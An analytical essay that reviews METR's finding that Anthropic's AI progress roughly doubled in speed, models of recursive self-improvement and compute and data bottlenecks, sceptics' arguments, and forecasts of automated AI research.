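| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about METR's choice of method. Changing the method lowers the bottom of the range to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, so the wider range better reflects the uncertainty.

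Including other developers lowers the figure to 1.4, and METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise would be a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The public scores aren't enough to tell which is right.

A single larger model could cause a one-time jump, after which progress would continue at the old rate, while AI speeding up research could cause a lasting increase in the rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was just a jump at Mythos. Including unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

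dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, an informal reanalysis of METR's chart, finds that a mixture fits quite well: a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. With so few models, choosing between this and METR's single steeper line is partly a matter of taste. But if the mixture is right, the part of the acceleration that might last is smaller than the headline figure.

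Growth in models' time horizons is less clear evidence of an acceleration. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic reports that time horizons have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But in its own examples, they doubled about 4.5 times in the year from March 2024, from four minutes to an hour and a half, and only three times in the next year, to 12 hours. Three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction. METR also said that Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, was near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

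AECI has a similar problem. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has warned that models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, so if AECI starts rising twice as fast, the models may not be improving twice as fast at open-ended work such as choosing research projects.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI help, and AI would be responsible for a little under 40% of current progress.

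METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute has kept growing, though, and that growth contributes to the rates both before and after the acceleration. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably helped in late 2025. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) gives RL as an example of something that made progress easier for a while. That fits the evidence that early increases in RL compute cost little and produced large gains.

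If METR's guess is roughly right, at least one company has a working feedback loop in which its models help its researchers improve the next models faster. METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The loop therefore still depends on people to choose the projects and judge the results.

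Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In August, it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

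The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing says only that the company "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the policy's early warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

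### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are missing. Outsiders can therefore argue about the AECI chart, but they can't check the 80% figure or METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

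The redacted evidence might not persuade everyone even if Anthropic released it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. That makes METR's judgement more important. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its conclusion didn't simply confirm what it expected. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had also discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

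METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part of the plan midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI were speeding up research in general, public discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this acceleration in all the public data its researchers could find. Discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. New results in mathematics had accelerated somewhat, though these are harder to count. Discovery of optimisations (better solutions to problems such as making an algorithm faster) showed no dramatic acceleration.

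The note dates from August 2026, two months before OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, so its finding on mathematics is probably out of date. The finding on optimisations is the most relevant to AI research, because more efficient algorithms are one of the main ways to get a better model from the same chips. It suggests that models can be very good at a kind of task, as Claude is at speeding up a small training program, without such improvements accumulating much faster worldwide.

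It is weaker evidence about what happens inside AI companies. METR says it is quite plausible that these companies are making discoveries they don't disclose, and a company that found a cheaper way to train a frontier model would want to keep it from its competitors.

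## When feedback speeds progress up and when it fades

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This describes a working feedback loop, but it doesn't show whether the loop could continue without a growing supply of chips and researchers. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find.

### A model with one number

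Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips. Suppose it depends on *R*, all the research done so far:

A = R^r

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. Doubling total research multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*, which is about 2.3 if *r* is 1.2 and about 1.6 if *r* is 0.7.

Now let AI do all the research on those chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so new research arrives at a rate proportional to *A*. Putting the two relations together gives

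growth rate of A = constant × A^(1 − 1/r)

When *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. When *r* is below 1, growth slows down. When *r* is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant.

The same result follows without calculus. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.2) ≈ 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. The doubling therefore takes 1.78/2 = 0.89 times as long, or 11% less time. At *r* = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 35% more time. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones look like this:

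| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 16 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| 5th | 39 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| 10th | 174 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

### How Forethought estimated r

The best-known estimate comes from the research group Forethought. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the median at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from one measurement and adjusted it five times:

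| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Measured: each doubling of researchers doubled the training efficiency of image-recognition models 1.4 times | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would no longer be growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get ever larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
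| Returns will probably have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments affect the final *r* more than the measurement does. For the second row, Davidson and Houlden doubled *r* as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 gives a final *r* of 1.02, which means barely any acceleration, and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5. Their range implies about a 60% chance that *r* is above 1, and they call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

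In their full model, progress also speeds up or slows down more gradually than in the simple one. Twice as many AI researchers do less than twice as much research, because they duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden capture both effects in a number *p*, which is about 0.3 in their central case. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, so progress still speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. At *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last, and at *r* = 0.7 it takes 9% more.

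They also assume that software has a limit, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that fully automates AI research, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. If the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, that happens after a roughly 50-fold gain in efficiency. In their central case, progress therefore accelerates only briefly.

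Progress could still speed up sharply before it fades, because automation itself gives it an initial boost. Davidson and Houlden guess that software would at first improve eight times faster than it recently has, with a range from 2 to 32. They estimate that software has been doubling about every three months, so a doubling would take 11 days. One objection, made in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that no cycle of the loop can be shorter than the training run it includes. Davidson and Houlden tried a variant in which some of the efficiency gains go towards shorter training runs, and reached much the same conclusion. They put the chance that the loop produces more than three years of progress in one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

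### The loop at its present strength

Forethought's *r* describes a company in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper led from METR, estimated how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without outside help if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from efficiency) > 1

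They note that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been roughly tripling each year, so the first factor, the return on research input, is 1. For the last factor, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) goes with a rise of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

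The evidence for the middle factor is weak. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

At 9%, the three factors multiply to 0.56. A 1% improvement from outside the loop then produces another 0.56%, which produces another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. The loop more than doubles the effect of new chips and staff, but its gains fade without them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar measure, which it calls a reproduction number, and points out that progress can be rapid while this number is below 1. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. METR's finding that progress has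 doubled in speed therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's number is above or below 1.

Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration very loose. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would mean the loop is weaker. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

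Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that progress stayed above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but some of those have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can only double in speed. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve make up most of the cost. AI could also get much better at optimising algorithms but little better at most other work.

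### When thinking can't replace experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a hundredth as much compute as before.

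The effect on research depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe this with the formula

research = (½L^s + ½C^s)^(1/s)

where *L* is labour, *C* is compute and *s* sets how easily one replaces the other. With compute fixed at 1, the formula gives:

| Labour | Labour replaces compute easily (s = ½) | In between (s near 0) | Labour can't replace compute well (s = −1) |
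|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times the research | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 times | 100 times | 2.0 times |

In the last column, adding labour can at most double the research. Once the loop reaches that cap, research proceeds at a constant rate, and even with *r* at 1.2 each doubling of efficiency takes 78% longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden's model uses the assumption in the middle column, that more labour always helps but by less and less.

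Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula and got opposite answers. One difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Researchers can make much more progress with fixed compute if small experiments are a reliable guide than if they have to test ideas near full scale.

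Compute can also become part of the loop. Better models earn more revenue, revenue buys chips, and chips produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the research loop, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. Previous gains would then pay for some of the "bought gains" of earlier sections. But the economic loop is slower, because it depends on customers, power stations and planning permission. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

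### Improvements that only work at scale

Compute may also limit the loop because inventions such as the transformer save more computation in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer buys more compute.

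In an essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve *r*. If *r* started at 1.2, it would fall to 0.6, and each doubling in the simple model would take 59% longer than the last. He considers this a very plausible way for an intelligence explosion to fail.

But halving 1.2 may count some of the effect twice, because one of the steps that produced the 1.2 had already cut *r* from 3 to 1.7 to account for hardware that stops growing. If the halving replaced that cut instead of adding to it, the final figure would be about 1.05, right at the dividing line.

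Researchers may have found so many inventions of this kind because they kept getting more compute. A company with fixed compute would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that dependence on scale can support an argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

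### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra infers from METR's finding how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Suppose chips and software each used to contribute half a unit of progress per year. If progress doubles to two units and chips still contribute half a unit, software must contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If software originally contributed two-thirds of the progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

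Labour is only one input to better software. Cotra assumes the middle column of the table above, where doubling the research from the same compute takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The range is now 4 to 9.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At the old pace of discovery, growth in staff and compute offset the rising difficulty. At the new pace, difficulty rises faster, so labour must keep growing just to maintain the speed. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the speedup is about tenfold. This is as if every researcher had ten days to work for each calendar day, which is worth far more than ten times the staff.

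Anthropic employees' informal reports of a roughly 12-fold gain fit this well, but self-reports have been a poor guide to productivity. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate, because squaring magnifies any error. Suppose AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, and chips and software used to contribute equally. Before the last step of the calculation, METR's main estimate of 1.9 then implies about six times the labour. Estimates of 1.3 and 3, which METR said wouldn't surprise it, imply about 2 times and 18 times.

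The acceleration is also evidence about how much compute limits progress. If labour substituted for compute as poorly as in the table's last column, no amount of AI labour could have tripled the pace of software research. Davidson agrees that METR's findings count against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck. But they don't test the milder view he finds more plausible, in which compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. They also don't show what would happen with fixed compute, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing.

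### The sceptics' case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

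His chart of the loop credits the model by Cunningham and colleagues, yet their own figures imply that the loop needs to be only 1.8 times stronger. Much of the gap could come from two assumptions: how much AI has helped researchers, and whether to count that help in full or to allow for compute being the other half of research. Keeping the paper's other numbers, including the 16 points, the loop would have to be stronger by these factors:

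| AI makes researchers | Counted in full | Labour is half of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as productive | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 4 times as productive | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 times as productive | 1.1 | 2.1 |

A twofold gain, with labour as half of research, falls within Naam's range. Assuming a twofold gain is defensible because a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cotra's tenfold figure brings the loop much closer to the threshold, but still below it. The bottom row makes the loop look slightly stronger than it is, because Anthropic's latest models have gained more than 16 points. However, every row averages over the whole period since February 2025, and we now need to know how much the most recent points added.

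Naam published this in September 2026, before METR's November findings, and his claim that there were no signs of acceleration has held up worst. His later evidence concerns the length of task that AI can handle in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google. By extrapolation, the best models could complete tasks of about 27 hours with 80% reliability on 1 September. The companies' data put the figure at around 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam also calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's report irresponsible.

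Such short tasks are compatible with a large speed-up, because a researcher can hand out many at once and discard the failures. But they suggest that people still do much of the work of choosing tasks and combining the results, which limits how far labour can grow before AI takes over those jobs too.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in March 2026 that the feedback loop weakens, partly because AI can automate only some kinds of research. Agents are good at improving one number, such as the loss on a test set, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that intelligence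 gets harder to understand as science progresses.

Lambert thinks adding more agents doesn't make up for this, because they increasingly repeat each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment that supports him, in which METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than it did for people.

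In *Where I stand on RSI*, written in September, Lambert (2026) points to further losses that have little to do with the models. Chips, money and company politics all constrain a large training run, and AI can do little about them. He accepts that designing and running experiments may soon be ten times faster, but he doesn't accept that forming hypotheses and building intuition will speed up as much, because people still have to understand the results and agree on them. He expects AI mainly to keep progress going as scaling gets more expensive. A fundamental breakthrough that took imagination would change his mind.

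Losses like these multiply, so if a loop has four stages and each passes on 80% of the improvement it receives, the whole loop passes on only 41%. Lambert gives no figures of his own, so his account explains why the loop might be weak but doesn't show that it is. Both of his essays predate METR's assessment.

Davidson has considered how that assessment changes his view of each stage. More capable models seem to supply much more research labour than he had thought. Turning that labour into research looks only slightly easier, because compute could still limit it later. Research also seems to yield a bit more progress than he had assumed. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but adds that it "could still go either way".

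### Data better than any human's

The growth model has no separate term for data. This looks like a serious omission, since people may not write enough text to keep pretraining growing beyond the early 2030s. But Davidson investigated whether data limits would stop the feedback loop and doubted that they would.

He doesn't think the amount of data matters much, because better software gets the same ability from less compute and less text, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a harder problem. Developers have improved it largely by extracting what people already know. They filter web pages, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build training environments out of existing software. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI is better than the best people, this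 method stops working, and AI would have to make better data than any that exists, by thinking for longer about each example or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve.

New inventions bring a related problem, which Davidson calls a paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the transformer because their training data includes millions of articles, answers and programs that people have written about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a handful of AI-written papers won't be enough for models that need far more examples than people do. The system could write the material itself, but that takes time and compute.

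Davidson argues that both problems slow every step, but that each step is still shorter than the last. Suppose AI would have taken four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. The second still takes a quarter as long as the first. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the total time.

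The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the handicap stays the same size. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling in the simple model is 11% shorter than the last, so a handicap that grew by 12% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. In Davidson and Houlden's fuller model, each doubling is only 3% shorter, so a handicap that grew by about 3.5% would be enough.

There is some evidence that the handicap would grow. R-Zero's self-play loop, which had no verifier, produced fewer valid questions and less accurate labels as it went on, though a frontier model would judge its own work better. Where a proof checker or a test suite can mark the answers, there is less reason to expect the handicap to grow. The argument is therefore strongest for mathematics and code, and weakest for choosing what to research.

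The historical trend may also be a poor guide to how fast AI could create knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data might account for most software progress. If it does, past progress may partly reflect how fast developers could extract knowledge from people. The 1.4 that Forethought's estimate starts from is probably less affected, because research on image recognition has mostly used the same standard data sets for years. But that reason doesn't apply to the later adjustments for language models.

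Davidson himself notes that data in many fields has already come close to the best human quality, so the effect may be small if progress there hasn't slowed. He also raises the possibility that improving data gets steadily harder as it approaches the human level and then stops getting harder, in which case passing that level would raise *r*.

A reader of Davidson's essay objected that the loop may not accelerate at all until AI learns from as few examples as people do, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field. Davidson's account is compatible with this objection. He thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay when AI takes over AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but far less material that shows good judgement about what to try next.

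## What forecasts assumed and how they have fared

Models of the feedback loop allow for anything from a short burst of progress to an explosive one. Forecasters have still put dates on these outcomes, and some of their predictions can already be checked against what happened. Most forecasts start from one of two measures, METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, so flaws in these measures carry over into the forecasts.

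### Time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the results go into a logistic curve, which has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

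Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 2/3, the agent completes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 39% of 8-hour ones. Its 50% time horizon is 4 hours, and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

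A model with a 50% success rate across tasks can be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a larger set of tasks:

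| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, new tasks | About 3.5 months | 11 times |

The last row is an average from *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. The two middle rows cover the same period with different tasks, so the choice of tasks alone can change the doubling time by a fifth.

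The time-horizon scale itself may explain some of the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024 and early 2025, just when the trend seemed to steepen.

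METR's tasks are also too short to measure the best models well, and METR calls any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are few long tasks and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses than for short tasks.

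The tasks also differ from most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human completion times come from people who know no more about the project than a new employee would. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, the newest models' designs were "borderline above the bar", while those from models of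 a year earlier were "clearly below" it. This suggests that judgement is improving, but nobody has a reliable doubling time for it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks, so it can keep going when models max out any one of them. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near that difficulty. Epoch estimates all three together from the published scores, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150.

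For example, the ARC-AGI benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and an α of 0.21. A model rated 150 on the index should score 72% on it. GPT-6 Astra, at 169, should score 99.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, should score 99.8%. These scores are too close to separate the two models, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

The estimates are also less exact than they look. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that interval covers more than five months of progress. The size of a point also depends on the statistical model, and *General capability* compares the scale to IQ in this respect.

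### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI first estimated that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October. OpenAI released the first reasoning models between those dates, in September. Either the estimated dates are imprecise or something other than reasoning models had already begun to speed up progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. For the index, time horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and a set of mathematics tests, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

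A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL hasn't focused on. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress in other areas may have sped up less.

### Was it a one-time gain from RL?

*METR Time Horizons* argued that the faster pace would fade once the easy early increases in RL ran out, as Ord's estimates also suggest. In 2026 or 2027, time horizons would return to doubling every seven months. Two years of faster growth would still leave them about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

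The timing supports part of this. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers with their coding, so that help can't explain the acceleration. Readers of the original post also noticed that 80% time horizons rose steeply until OpenAI's o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope, although 50% time horizons did not.

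The slowdown hadn't appeared in the index by November 2026:

| Date | Best public score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 137 | – |
| November 2025 | 153 | 16 |
| November 2026 | 174 | 21 |

If progress had returned in November 2025 to 6 points a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for models without a reasoning stage, the best score would have reached about 159 a year later.

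The forecast runs to the end of 2027, but it did badly in its first year. Its mechanism could still be right, because other sources of progress may have offset falling returns from RL, and the index combines the effects of both.

An opposite mistake is to treat one good model as a new trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined Claude Mythos Preview's jump on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026. Progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. At a speed-up between these, which the essay called unlikely to last, time horizons would double every month and exceed five years of full-time work by the end of 2026.

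Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. With six more months of data, METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, very close to the lower figure.

### Forecasts from trends and from compute

In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised that to allow for a possible acceleration. Three weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's original tasks can't be used to check the new forecast because they can't measure anything close to 100 hours.

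Other forecasts assume that companies will keep buying more chips. *METR Time Horizons* describes a view once common in the AI companies, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would come either soon or much later. Spending can grow rapidly for a few more years, but keeping that pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If the build-up doesn't produce AGI, progress then slows to the rate that better chips and algorithms allow. The post's own median forecast was about three years.

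In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd expected something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued. If progress accelerated, they could arrive in one or two years. Todd thought Mythos Preview was more likely a fluke or an unusually large training run than the start of a feedback loop.

### Forecasts from automated research

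The most dramatic forecasts assume that AI will take over AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted this would happen during 2027. Its authors later moved their dates back. In August 2026 the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

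Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They read METR's report as showing that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the *AI 2027* scenario did not reach until about five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

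They used several methods to reach the new date:

| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in models' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's self-reported productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
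| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because they share much of their evidence: METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures and the opinions of Anthropic's staff. The method in the last row also keeps only the simulated runs that match a surprisingly high speed-up. This selects the fastest runs, so it will give an early date even if METR's estimate is too high. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for the whole acceleration were 1.3. When Lifland and colleagues also required a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later.

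Cotra made a simpler extrapolation in November, that superintelligence will arrive within a year if the roughly tenfold speed-up of Anthropic's researchers keeps growing as AI improves. METR's assessment doesn't establish that condition. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a less extreme forecast, a 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

### Too slow and too fast at once

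Naam is sceptical of an intelligence explosion but accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, citing the Forecasting Research Institute's work on forecasters' accuracy. Cotra's January forecast and the AI Futures model both underestimated progress too.

But forecasts of how long a task AI can handle in real work have been much too high. Naam compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Estimates that convert the same models' index scores into 80% time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times either company's figure. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

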